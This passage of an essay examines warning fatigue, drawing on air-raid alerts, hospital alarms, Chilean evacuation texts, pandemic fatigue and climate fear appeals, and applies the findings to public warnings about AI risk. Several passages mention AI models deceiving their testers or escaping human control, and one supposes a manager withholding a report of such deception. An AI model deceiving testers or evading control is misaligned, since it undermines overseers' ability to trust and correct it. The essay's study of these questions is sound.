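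After four years, the alarms still had some effect. *After narrow escape, air raid sirens spark panic for a Kyiv child* (Reuters, 2026) describes a six-year-old who became terrified of sirens after a blast hit her apartment. *How air raid alerts are paralyzing Kyiv* (Zoh, Kelm and Garasym, 2026) reports that the city came to a standstill when jet-powered drones brought a surge of alerts from late August 2026. The standstill may be partly due to businesses closing during alerts, whether or not their customers are afraid.

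### Hospital alarms

Doctors and nurses hear far more alarms than the residents of Kharkiv. *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, cites an academic hospital whose intensive care monitors produced 187 warnings per patient per day. In another study, primary care clinicians received more than 100 alerts a day. Prescribers override the vast majority of software warnings about dangerous doses or drug combinations, including those labelled "critical".

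A Boston Globe investigation in 2011 linked more than 200 patient deaths over five years to staff who failed to respond properly to monitor alarms. AHRQ describes a teenager who received 38 times the intended dose of an antibiotic, in large part because colleagues had told the prescribing doctor to "just ignore the alerts".

That advice was fairly good for most alerts but bad for one. The great majority of these warnings have no clinical importance, so hospital staff face alarms that are false or useless as well as too numerous. Hospitals are therefore a poor place to test whether people tire of *accurate* warnings, but they do show what happens when someone must find a few important signals among hundreds of others.

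Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguished two possible causes of alert fatigue in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Clinicians may be overloaded, with too much work and too many alerts to pick out the informative ones. Or they may become desensitised by seeing the same alert repeatedly, which is closer to habituation. A quieter shift would help an overloaded nurse, but a desensitised one might still ignore the familiar message.

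Staff who receive more alerts tend to pay less attention to them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than ten. The nurses with more alerts may also have had sicker patients and less time. Of the 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors in *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 found mainly negative effects, and some staff deliberately disabled the alarms. But 14 found mainly positive effects, so a hospital can add alarms without doing harm.

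The obvious remedy is to remove trivial alerts and let only severe ones interrupt people. Aircraft designers already do something similar, giving pilots very few minor warnings. In medicine, the results are more limited than one would expect. A programme for American veterans' clinics redesigned alerts and trained doctors to manage them. It slightly reduced the number of alerts, but that doesn't show that doctors paid more attention to those that remained. Individual hospitals have managed to rank alerts by severity, but AHRQ finds no consensus on the best approach. Software companies also hesitate to remove any alert, because a patient harmed without a warning might sue.

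Clinicians don't object to all alerts. One doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* wanted an additional alert for when all of a patient's blood tests were back. The same doctor dismissed prompts that popped up when a patient's chart was opened for some other purpose.

### Evacuation messages in Chile

Wildfires around Valparaíso killed 137 people in February 2024. For *Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts*, Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues (2025) used records from about 580,000 phones to see how people responded to the first evacuation message and to later ones. They counted the phones connected to each mobile tower and compared the count with normal days:

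index = (phones now − phones normally) / (phones now + phones normally)

The index is 0 when the number of phones is normal and −1 when all have gone. Within about an hour and a half of the first message, at 16:45 on 2 February, the number of connected phones had dropped by more than 80% in some areas. It also dropped sharply in areas that received no warning, so the researchers estimated how much further the index fell where people had been told to leave. They did the same for the next day's first message.

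| Area | Extra change after the first message, 2 February | Extra change after the first message, 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer | −0.36 | +0.05 |
| Middle | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Richer | −0.11 | −0.07 |

Elejalde and colleagues describe the warnings' effect as about ten times smaller on the second day than on the first, and suggest alert fatigue as an explanation. In richer areas, though, the effect was still nearly two-thirds as large as on the first day. The first day's effect was small there because most people left whether or not they received a warning.

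Fatigue is also only one possible explanation. The response was weak on the second day even in communities that had received no warning on the first, so repeated messages to the same people cannot fully explain it. By then everybody knew about the fire, many could see where it was, and those most willing to leave may already have gone. A second message often repeats news that people have already acted on. The data come from a single phone company and show only whether a phone was connected, so a network failure could look like an evacuation.

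### What carries over to AI warnings

People who obey a siren have to get out of bed and go to a cellar, perhaps several times in one night. Most readers of a news story about a deceptive AI model don't have to do anything right away. Nobody loses sleep or wages by heeding the story, so the part of Ukrainian fatigue that came from the growing burden of taking shelter has no counterpart here. The 8–15% estimate doesn't carry over either, because it depends on how movement protects people from missiles. AI warnings are also much rarer than air-raid alerts. Lichtenberg's handful of notable departures and mass statements since 2023 is smaller than the number of sirens that sound in Kharkiv in a day.

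People can stop paying attention to a repeated warning even when they believe it and responding is no burden. This effect, called habituation, could well apply to AI news. It happens fastest with weak stimuli, and a headline about a laboratory test that harmed nobody is a weak stimulus. If habituation spreads to similar stimuli, someone tired of robot films might skim past a report of real misalignment because it looks like more of the same. That would support premise 3 of the argument, but laboratory studies of habituation usually use simple stimuli such as sounds or touches. Experiments on readers would be needed to show whether it spreads from a film plot to a news report.

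Habituation also predicts that attention will recover after a break. AI warnings come in bursts, and the long gaps between them should allow this recovery. An unfamiliar kind of incident should also attract more attention than another open letter. In Ukraine, phone data showed nearly twice the response to an alert among people 275 km closer to the front line. An AI failure that affects readers' own bank or hospital might similarly get the attention of people who ignore general warnings, although the novelty would wear off if such failures became common.

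Some people get AI alarms about as often as hospital staff get medical ones. An employee who reviews automated reports of suspicious model behaviour may see hundreds of trivial cases for each serious one, and must decide quickly how to handle every report. Alarm fatigue is a more immediate danger for that employee than for a voter who reads about AI once a week.

If voters had only grown used to warnings about AI, they would click on fewer stories about misbehaving models but give much the same answers in polls about how dangerous AI is. Similarly, Ukrainians who had stopped going to shelters still ranked missiles as their greatest danger. If voters' stated belief in the danger also fell, habituation alone would not explain it.

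## Pandemic fatigue and tiredness of health messages

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments asked people to keep their distance from one another for months and repeated the request almost daily. Officials and journalists soon began to talk about "pandemic fatigue". Some meant that people had tired of the precautions, others that people had tired of hearing about them. The two don't always go together. A person may stop listening to health bulletins but keep wearing a mask out of habit, or follow the news closely and still go to parties.

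### Definitions of pandemic fatigue

*Pandemic fatigue* (2020), published in October by the European office of the World Health Organization (WHO), defined the term as "demotivation to follow recommended protective behaviours" that emerges gradually. A month later, the office changed the definition to "distress which can result in demotivation", so a person could have pandemic fatigue and still follow every rule. The WHO description on the website of UNRIC, a United Nations information centre, adds complacency, alienation, hopelessness and a loss of motivation to look for information.

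That October the office's director, Hans Kluge, estimated that fatigue had reached over 60% in some cases. He acknowledged that countries measured it differently, according to Medical Xpress' *WHO calls for action against rising 'pandemic fatigue'* (2020). This makes it hard to know from the estimate what people were tired of.

*Expressions of pandemic fatigue on digital platforms*, which compares competing definitions of pandemic fatigue, mentions a study that measured fatigue by a drop in precautions rather than by tiredness itself. By that measure, any drop counts as fatigue, even if people stopped taking precautions because infections had fallen or because they had been vaccinated.

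### Masks and distancing

The broadest evidence on precautions comes from an international team, which describes its project in *Flagging vs rising adherence* (Springer Nature Communities). The team analysed 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries, collected between April and November 2020, and phone location data from 124 countries. Survey respondents reported their behaviour on a five-point scale. Because governments repeatedly tightened and loosened their rules over this period, the researchers adjusted for how strict the rules were. They then compared people's behaviour with how people behaved in the first 30 days after each country introduced its first mandatory measure.

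| Precaution | Change after 5–6 months | Change after 7–8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding gatherings | −0.68 | −0.54 |
| Avoiding going out | −0.54 | −0.46 |
| Wearing a mask | +0.73 | +0.99 |

The team had expected adherence to fall steadily, but mask wearing kept rising, and distancing fell by about 15% at its lowest point before recovering slightly. The phone data, which don't depend on people's honesty, showed the same pattern for distancing. At the lowest point, the extra time that people spent at home had shrunk by 44%.

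If people had simply become tired of the pandemic, or of being told what to do, we would expect them to have given up masks as well. Wearing a mask takes little effort and people get used to it, while avoiding friends arguably gets harder with each month. The researchers thought this difference in effort could explain the results, but they also noted that masks had become easier to buy and that wearing one had become normal. A small Swedish follow-up found the same pattern in a country where masks were not official advice. In *Adherence to infection prevention measures and vaccine uptake among pregnant women* (2026), overall adherence declined between the first and last questionnaires, but more of the women wore masks.

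Financial strain doesn't seem to be the main reason people distanced less over time. Distancing declined more steeply in rich countries than in poor ones, though poorer countries had started from a lower level, and unemployed people did not give up faster than people with jobs. Perhaps money determines whether people can stay at home in the first place, while loneliness and boredom determine how long they keep it up.

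Distancing also declined less in countries where people generally trust one another. When distancing was at its weakest, visits to shops and leisure venues had risen by about 15 percentage points in these countries, compared with 24 in low-trust countries. Trust in institutions made little difference. Staying at home protects others only if enough people do it, so it makes sense that those who expected their neighbours to break the rules gave up sooner.

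Campaigners who warn about catastrophic AI risk also ask for some things that are much harder to do than others. Telling a pollster that the government should regulate AI takes a few seconds. Giving up a useful AI tool at work is a daily sacrifice, and a company that slows its research may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. The pandemic results suggest that support for easy measures could last for years while willingness to make large sacrifices declines, even if campaigners issue few warnings. The results also suggest that companies and countries will keep to a slowdown longer if they believe the others are doing the same.

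### Whether the fatigue was real

The British psychologists Stephen Reicher and John Drury argued in *Pandemic fatigue?* (January 2021) that the idea of pandemic fatigue misrepresented the public. They wrote that over 90% of people in the UK were still following the rules on hygiene, distancing and masks most of the time, citing surveys and observations in public places. A YouGov poll that month found that 85% supported the new lockdown and 77% thought it should have come sooner.

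They thought that people overestimated rule-breaking because a house party makes the news and a family watching television at home does not. They also worried that people who believe everyone else is ignoring the rules may start to ignore them too.

The main exception was self-isolation. Only about 18% of people in Britain who were infected, or had been in contact with someone who was, fully stayed at home. Reicher and Drury blamed a lack of money, space and help with shopping. During the first lockdown, the poorest people were three times less likely to self-isolate than the richest but equally motivated to do so. Reicher and Drury put adherence as high as 95% in New York, where the city offered hotel rooms, cash and pet care. That figure came partly from a private communication with one of the mayor's advisers, and New York differs from Britain in many other ways. Still, a difference in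 mood is unlikely to explain a gap of 77 percentage points.

Their 90% figure is compatible with the decline in the 14 countries. Distancing began at about 4.2 on the five-point scale, so a 15% drop would leave it at about 3.6. Someone who used to avoid every gathering and now makes an exception for birthdays scores lower on the scale but still follows the rules most of the time. Reicher and Drury were right that most people kept following the rules, but the location data make it hard to accept that adherence didn't decline at all.

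The international team never measured how tired people were, so the decline may have had another cause. For example, people may have gone out more because they had learned how to do so safely. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* reports surveys that asked 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany about their fatigue directly. Those who reported more fatigue also reported taking fewer precautions, though this could partly be because people used fatigue as an excuse. In an experiment with 1,584 people, the researchers also manipulated the loss of motivation, which lowered people's intention to follow the advice. This is good evidence that fatigue can affect intentions, but not of how much it changed behaviour outside the experiment.

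The 2025 Dutch study *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence* also supports the sceptics. It followed a panel of 20,475 people through six surveys between December 2020 and March 2022. Support for most measures rose and fell with the severity of the pandemic and the strictness of the rules, as one would expect if people were paying attention. Adherence stayed mostly stable. But the first survey took place about nine months into the pandemic. By then, distancing in the 14-country data had already fallen and begun to level off, so the Dutch study could have missed the main decline.

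Together, the studies show a limited decline in adherence to the most burdensome precautions, mostly in the first half-year. Tiredness probably contributed to the decline, but none of the studies supports the claim that the public stopped caring.

### Delaying measures to save patience

British ministers had to decide what to do about fatigue before anyone had measured it. According to Reicher and Drury, people cited fatigue in March 2020 as a reason to delay the first restrictions, in October to delay a short "circuit breaker" lockdown, and in December to loosen the rules for Christmas. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, later testified that his chief scientific and medical advisers had repeatedly warned him about "behavioural fatigue", according to the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began as a British government unit. But Wood (2020), in *Government delayed lockdown over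 fears of ‘behavioural fatigue’*, reported that Robert West, a psychologist in the government's behavioural advisory group, said the concept doesn't exist in behavioural science.

The argument for waiting is that people's patience is limited, so a government should save it for the worst weeks. This has some basis, since the Behavioural Insights Team points out that people do tend to give up some things that take effort, such as resisting desserts or taking medicine once they feel better. But waiting saves patience only if it doesn't make the lockdown longer. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* (November 2025) concludes that earlier restrictions might have made the mandatory lockdown shorter or unnecessary. And in a German experiment described in *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time*, people objected to a lockdown mainly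 because of its length, and much less because of its strictness. If both findings are right, the UK's delay probably used up more patience than it saved.

The fear of fatigue also contributed to deaths. According to modelling that the Inquiry cites, a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 2020. We can't determine how many of these deaths were due to the fear of fatigue, because the Inquiry also blames poor testing and a general lack of urgency.

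In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025), Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, cites the advice on behavioural fatigue as an example of advice for which nobody was clearly accountable. Several teams in government worked on behaviour, and ministers made too little use of the expert group. Reicher, who belonged to that group and so had a stake in the matter, went further in *Witness Statement of Professor Stephen Reicher* (2023), accusing the government of fundamentally misunderstanding public psychology. In *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* (2025), Heneghan and Jefferson, two critics of the Inquiry, complain that its report never explains why the scientific advisers failed to challenge the assumption of behavioural fatigue.

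An AI company or a government agency could easily make the same mistake. Suppose its staff find a model deceiving its testers, and a manager holds the report back because he or she thinks the public has heard enough about rogue AI. The manager is betting that people's attention will be more useful later. The bet is hard to check because nobody can observe how the public would have reacted to an unpublished report. In March 2020 the ministers found out within weeks that most people would stay at home, but the manager might go on believing in fatigue indefinitely.

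### Burden and political discontent

Some people who were worn out by the pandemic turned against the government rather than breaking the rules. Jørgensen and colleagues surveyed people in seven European countries and the United States in 2020 and 2021. According to the summary in *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support*, they found that fatigue grew with time, with stricter rules, and when the pandemic became less severe. People seem to have tired most when governments asked a lot of them and the danger looked small.

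*The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity* tracked the same people over time in four Western democracies. When people felt more burdened and felt more strongly that society's shared rules were breaking down, they became less satisfied with the political system and more likely to believe and share misinformation. Their solidarity with other people did not fall. Because the study compared each person's answers with their own earlier ones, fixed traits such as a suspicious temperament cannot explain the result. But people who were losing faith in the government for other reasons may have begun to find its rules more burdensome.

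AI warnings might cause similar resentment if governments restricted popular AI tools to prevent a catastrophe that most voters could see no sign of.

### Message fatigue

Researchers usually measure message fatigue, or weariness of the messages themselves, with a four-part questionnaire by So and colleagues. It measures how much people feel that they have heard the messages too often (overexposure), that the messages repeat one another (redundancy), and that they are worn out (exhaustion) or bored (tedium) by them. A typical redundancy item, used in *The Role of Fear, Hope, Message Fatigue, and Message Shocking Value*, is "Messages about COVID-19 are all beginning to sound the same to me."

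People can be tired of a message and still willing to act on it. *The Relationship between Future Anxiety Due to COVID-19 and Vigilance* used the exhaustion items, one of which is "Health messages about COVID-19 make me want to sigh." The average answer was 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly more tired than neutral. The same participants averaged 5.3 on questions about whether they would sacrifice convenience, wear masks without being required to, and look out for vulnerable people.

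Interest in information fell as the pandemic went on. In a survey of over 2,500 British adults by the charity Sense about Science, the share who said they were "very aware" of the rules fell from 50% in the first six months to 29% (UnHerd, 2021). Tiredness may be only part of the reason. The Inquiry found that complicated and changing rules had made it hard for people to know which ones applied, so some people may have felt less aware because they were confused.

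People who are tired of health messages may also resist them. *Investigating Oral Health Information Avoidance Among Chinese Young Adults* (2026) cites earlier studies that link fatigue with avoiding health information. It is unclear whether fatigue causes the avoidance, because people who dislike a subject from the start will probably both avoid it and say they are sick of it.

There seems to be no fixed number at which health messages become too many. In a Dutch field study of advice on preventing respiratory infections, *‘Cough and sneeze into your elbow’* (2026), men were most willing to comply if they had seen the messages once or twice, and women if they had seen them more often. The researchers suggest that men may be quicker to resist persuasion. They interpret the result cautiously, as they should, because differences between subgroups often turn out to be due to chance.

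The number of official messages is also a poor guide to how much people have heard about a risk. *Tailoring dengue health communication* (2025) compared regions with high and low risk of dengue, a disease spread by mosquitoes. People in the high-risk regions, who most need the messages, were more tired of them even when both groups received them equally often. The researchers attribute this to people in high-risk regions also learning about dengue from neighbours and their own experience. By the same reasoning, a software engineer whose colleagues often argue about AI risk could be much more tired of the subject than a nurse who has read the same number of newspaper articles.

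Fatigue with one danger might spread to another. *Sepsis brought him to his knees* (2025), an interview study of Canadian survivors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, identifies message fatigue as a barrier to a public campaign. It notes that current sepsis campaigns repeat advice familiar from COVID-19, such as washing hands and getting vaccinated. People tired of that advice may stop listening before they learn what sepsis is. This is a concern about a planned campaign and not a measured effect, but it closely matches the fear that people will ignore real evidence of misalignment because it sounds like an old film.

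The questionnaire could help test that fear. Researchers could ask people whether warnings about AI all sound the same to them, then show half of them another general warning and the other half a detailed report of a real incident. If message fatigue is the problem, the people most tired of warnings should respond less than others to the general warning but about as much as others to the incident report. If they respond weakly to both, shortening or rewording the warnings probably won't be enough.

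## Fear, hopelessness and missed deadlines in climate messaging

People may also turn away from a warning the first time they hear it, because it frightens them and they see nothing they can do about it. Psychologists have studied this since the 1950s, mostly through *fear appeals*, messages that describe a danger to make people act against it. Most of the experiments concern health, but climate change is more like catastrophic AI risk, because both threaten whole societies over many years and individuals can do little about either.

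### The theory of fear appeals

In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified three ways people defend themselves against a frightening message. As *Appeal to fear in health care* summarises them, some people stop paying attention, some become hostile to the speaker and reject the argument, and others forget the message, lose interest in the topic or play down the threat. A campaigner could easily mistake any of these reactions for fatigue.

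The *extended parallel process model*, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992, tries to predict when people will act and when they will defend themselves. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* describes two steps:

1. People judge the threat. They ask how bad it would be (severity) and how likely it is to affect them (susceptibility). If the threat seems small, they have no reason to go further.
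2. If the threat seems large, they judge efficacy. They ask whether the recommended action would work (*response efficacy*) and whether they could carry it out (*self-efficacy*).

People who answer yes in the second step try to reduce the danger, while the rest try to reduce their fear. For example, a driver who has read about crashes caused by texting may put the phone away or decide that he can text and drive safely. People can also manage fear by avoiding the subject, rejecting the message or minimising the threat, according to *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026).

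If the theory is right, AI warnings could fail because people believe them and feel helpless. More accurate or less frequent warnings would not help these people, and stronger evidence might make them avoid the subject more.

### What the experiments found

According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

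On average, the experiments support the first view. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling about 27,000 participants. People who saw a fear appeal scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on attitudes, intentions or behaviour than people who saw a milder message or none. That would put about 61% of them above the comparison group's average, compared with 50% if the fear appeal made no difference.

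In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) looked only at intentions and behaviour and found a similar average of 0.31. Both teams then compared different kinds of message.

| Feature of the message | Source | Effect with it | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any statement about efficacy | Tannenbaum and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Asks for something people do only once | Tannenbaum and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.21 |
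| Says that the recommended action works | Bigsby and Albarracín | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Says that people are able to do it | Bigsby and Albarracín | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Efficacy clearly matters, but messages without it still had a positive effect on average. This contradicts the stronger version of the theory, which predicts that they will backfire. Messages did backfire in some experiments. In Smalec and Klingle's study of messages about bulimia, the effect was 1.40 when the message described getting help as easy and −0.60 when the message described getting help as hard. Each figure comes from only 22 people, so chance may account for much of the gap.

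Telling people that an action works also seems to matter more than telling them that they can do it. This may be because most of the experiments recommended fairly easy actions, such as getting vaccinated. The evidence for this difference is thin, since Bigsby and Albarracín found only one experiment that varied the two kinds of efficacy separately.

A message that doesn't mention efficacy can still reach people who already feel capable of acting. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung already knows that quitting would help. Few readers of an article about AI escaping human control could name a comparable action, so the experiments probably overstate how well warnings without a recommended action would work for AI.

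Extra fear doesn't seem to help either. Tannenbaum and colleagues could compare highly frightening messages with moderately frightening ones in 21 samples. The difference was −0.05, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. If the same is true of AI warnings, describing the danger in more gruesome detail won't help a campaigner whose audience is already frightened.

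Fear appeals also look weaker when the topic is the environment. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.55 for messages about cancer but only 0.06 for messages about the environment, the lowest of their ten topic categories. Tannenbaum and colleagues had found 0.24 for messages about the environment and society, but they also counted changes in attitude, which are easier to produce. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, also reports larger effects on attitudes than on intentions. Only one of those studies measured behaviour, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccination.

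These experiments provide little evidence about the effect of repeated warnings. A few old studies in Tannenbaum and colleagues' database compared different numbers of exposures. In Kirscht and Haefner's 1973 study, the effect was 0.22 after one exposure, 0.06 after two and −0.10 after three. In Horowitz's 1969 study, it was 0.37 after one exposure and 0.10 after several. Both declines are consistent with message fatigue, but Kirscht and Haefner based each figure on no more than 30 people, far too few to establish a trend.

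### Gloomy messages about the climate

In *Fear Won't Do It* (2009), Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole reported two British studies of how people respond to climate images and symbols. Frightening images caught people's attention and made climate change seem important, but also left them feeling helpless or remote from the problem. Images connected to everyday life made them feel more able to act. The studies were small and relied on what participants said they felt, so we can't tell from them whether the participants who felt helpless went on to do less.

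A much larger experiment, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), measured effort directly. It tested 11 kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" account of the consequences of climate change. A control group read a passage from a literary text instead. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about food and carbon emissions on social media.

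Finally, they could do up to eight pages of tedious work, searching 60 numbers on each page for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid to plant a tree for every page completed, 333,333 in total.

The gloomy message raised willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other message. But people who read it completed fewer pages of the tree-planting task than the control group. The message also lowered support for climate policies among people with weak or moderate belief in climate change.

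This fits the theory well. Sharing a post is easy, while the number task takes effort, and someone who thinks the planet is doomed may see no point in planting eight trees. Vlasceanu and colleagues mention helplessness as a possible explanation. But three other messages also reduced tree planting, and two of them were not gloomy. One asked participants to write a letter to a child who would read it in the future, and the other invited them to join in and work together.

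The length of the messages may explain the results better. Those that reduced planting also took the longest to get through, and participants may simply have wanted to finish the survey. When the researchers adjusted for time, some messages still reduced planting, but five others increased it.

The fourth message that reduced planting made climate change feel closer in time and place. But a later study with the same number task, *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* (2025), reports that doing so made people more willing to exert effort. The link between gloom and inaction is therefore plausible but unproven. There is better evidence that a message can spread widely without making people do more.

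Campaigners who judge AI warnings by their reach could wrongly assume that a widely shared warning leads people to act. The huge audience for Jacob Coxon's resignation post shows that people found it worth reading or passing on, but not that they did anything afterwards. Expert intuition doesn't help much either. In a forecasting exercise linked to the 63-country experiment, neither academics nor members of the public could accurately predict how the messages would affect tree planting.

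Many young people feel hopeless about the climate. In a 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, led by the psychotherapist Caroline Hickman, 56% agreed that humanity is doomed. The survey doesn't show where that belief came from. Frightening campaigns may have contributed, but so may floods, fires and governments that missed their own targets. Agreeing with the statement also doesn't mean that someone has given up.

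Telling people about their own part in the problem doesn't necessarily convince them that they can help solve it. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) reports that telling people the size of their carbon footprint, which environmental agencies widely recommend, failed to change their behaviour. People can learn from a footprint how much they emit, but not whether emitting less would make any difference.

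### Whether one worry crowds out another

The *finite pool of worry* hypothesis holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so their concern about one risk falls as their concern about another rises. It gained support after the 2008 recession, when public concern about climate change fell. If it applies to AI, a war or a financial crisis could undo the effect of years of warnings. The same idea underlies the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now.

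The COVID-19 pandemic was a severe test of the hypothesis. Sisco and colleagues found that attention to climate change fell while worry did not, and a British study found a close parallel. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020, after about three months of lockdown. Using the same people rules out the possibility that the second survey reached a more worried group.

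People's ratings of how serious climate change was did not change significantly on three of the four measures. The fourth, seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. During the lockdown, 43% of people called COVID-19 the bigger threat to the UK's future, and 42% called climate change the bigger threat. For the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% COVID-19.

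Meanwhile, the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%, though people did not think climate change was any less serious.

Climate protests and Australian wildfires during those 14 months might have increased concern and so hidden a crowding-out effect. Evensen and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the pandemic affected people's lives far more directly. They found that having read or heard about these events was not significantly related to whether a person's view of climate change had shifted. They suggest that climate change has become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry.

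According to *Risk Perception of the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, people who were more emotionally affected by the pandemic also saw climate change as more probable and more serious. Some people may be more anxious in general, so this doesn't show that one worry increases another, but it is hard to reconcile with a strict trade-off between worries.

Other studies do find a trade-off. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review, calls the evidence mixed and cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts. Perhaps long-held worries survive a new crisis better than recent worries do. If so, concern about AI, which most of the public acquired after 2022, could be easier to displace than concern about climate change was in 2020.

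### Twelve years left

Deadlines can make a distant danger feel urgent. In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published a report on how to limit global warming to 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels. In the report's scenarios that met this goal with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fell to about 45% below their 2010 level by 2030 and reached net zero around 2050.

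In 2018, newspapers reported that the world had 12 years, until 2030, to prevent a catastrophe. In January 2019 the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said young people felt the world would end in 12 years if nobody addressed climate change.

The IPCC had said that emissions need to fall sharply by 2030 if the world wants to stay below 1.5 °C. After that date the target slips out of reach, while the damage comes later and increases gradually. Warming of 1.6 °C would be worse than 1.5 °C, but it wouldn't end the world. The popular version turned the deadline for cutting emissions into the date of the disaster, which makes it look like a prediction that anyone can check in 2030.

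An earlier warning had caused the same confusion. In 1989 Noel Brown, an official of the UN Environment Programme, told the Associated Press that rising seas could wipe out entire nations if the world did not reverse global warming by the year 2000. Critics still cite this as a failed prediction, although Brown gave 2000 as the deadline for reversing the trend, not as the date of the floods.

In his Palladium essay, Landau-Taylor uses failed climate predictions more carefully. He accepts that scientists projected several degrees of warming and substantial disruption. In his view, activists, reporters and novelists then turned this into the baseless fear that the Earth would become uninhabitable. He adds that cities did not sink beneath the sea when predicted.

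But a predicted catastrophe can fail to happen because people heeded the warning, as in Mackie's second version of the fable, where the villagers scare the wolf away. Landau-Taylor counts toxic pollution among the failed predictions and says that industry was able to solve it, but he also notes that most wealthy countries mandated the improvements in the 1970s. Warnings about pollution presumably helped bring about those laws. Heeded warnings don't explain every failed prediction, though. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) forecast mass starvation within the 1970s, and it was wrong mainly because farmers grew far more food than he expected.

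There is little evidence that failed predictions of climate catastrophe reduce public trust in scientists. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck, in *Apocalypse Now? Communicating Extreme Forecasts* (2021), collected 79 such predictions made since 1970 and found that 48 had passed their date by the end of 2020. They argued that expired predictions damage credibility, but their count doesn't show whether the public remembers the predictions or holds them against scientists.

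The British panel offers an indirect test of whether the deadline struck many people as scaremongering, because its two surveys took place six and 20 months after the IPCC report, when talk of 12 years was common. If it had, more people should have agreed in the second survey that the media are too alarmist about climate change. Evensen and colleagues found no significant change. Slightly fewer people thought that claims about human influence on the climate were exaggerated, or that the evidence was unreliable. However, the deadline was still a decade away, so the panel cannot show how people react after a deadline passes.

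Landau-Taylor's own history suggests that failed predictions may matter less than critics assume. He thinks that models of "nuclear winter", in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sun and causes famine, did badly when tested against real fires in 1991 and 2017. Yet he attributes the decline in public fear mostly to the end of the Cold War and of the disarmament campaigns, after which the media rarely raised the subject.

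Deadlines may do more harm by weakening people's belief that action can work than by reducing their trust in those who issue the warnings. A 2030 deadline implies that acting before then would work, so once it passes, anyone who took it literally has reason to think that nothing will. Campaigners would then have to explain that every further tenth of a degree still matters, or set a new date and appear to be revising their claim only because the old date had passed.

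### How far the comparison with AI goes

Catastrophic AI risk resembles climate change in the ways that matter most for fear appeals. The danger is diffuse, it may lie years ahead, and no household can do much about it alone. Individuals can do even less about AI than about climate change. Flying less or insulating a house slightly reduces warming, but canceling a chatbot subscription has almost no influence on how a company trains its next model.

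Political action is the more promising response in both cases. *Credible Threat*, a 2020 study of attitudes to the coronavirus and climate change, found that people who saw either as a greater threat were more supportive of government spending on research to reduce it. A warning about AI could recommend supporting a specific law. The fear appeal experiments suggest that the warning should then explain how the law would reduce the danger, as well as how easy it is to write to a politician.

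The comparison is weaker on evidence, because climate scientists can point to a measured physical trend. The IPCC put warming at about 1 °C in 2017 and expected it to reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052 if warming continued at the same rate. When a journalist's or politician's deadline passes without disaster, anyone can look up the temperature record and see that the danger is still growing.

AI researchers can measure models' capabilities and record cases of misalignment, but they have no agreed measure of how close humanity is to losing control. More capable models are not necessarily more dangerous if methods for controlling them improve as quickly. So if a prominent AI warning fails to come true, the public will find it harder than with climate change to tell whether the danger was imaginary or is still coming. Climate scientists may have kept much of the public's trust through decades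 of exaggerated headlines partly because the temperature kept rising, and people who warn about AI can't count on the same protection.

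## Rogue-AI stories and whether they dull or sharpen attention

Most people saw rogue AI in films long before they read about it in the news. Premise 3 of the argument about AI warnings is that people put real evidence of misalignment in the same category as those films. Even if they do, a reader who thinks of *The Terminator* on seeing a report about a deceptive model might dismiss the report, find it easier to believe, or worry about the wrong part of it.

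### The parts of the story

*Great Expectations?* (2019), a study of what people expect from social robots, lists common themes of robot films, including the dangerous machine, the robot that wants life or consciousness, and the robot that is too intelligent. It connects such films with the "Frankenstein complex", a fear that robots will replace or dominate people. In the *Terminator* films, the machine becomes self-aware, turns hostile, has a robot body and revolts without warning.

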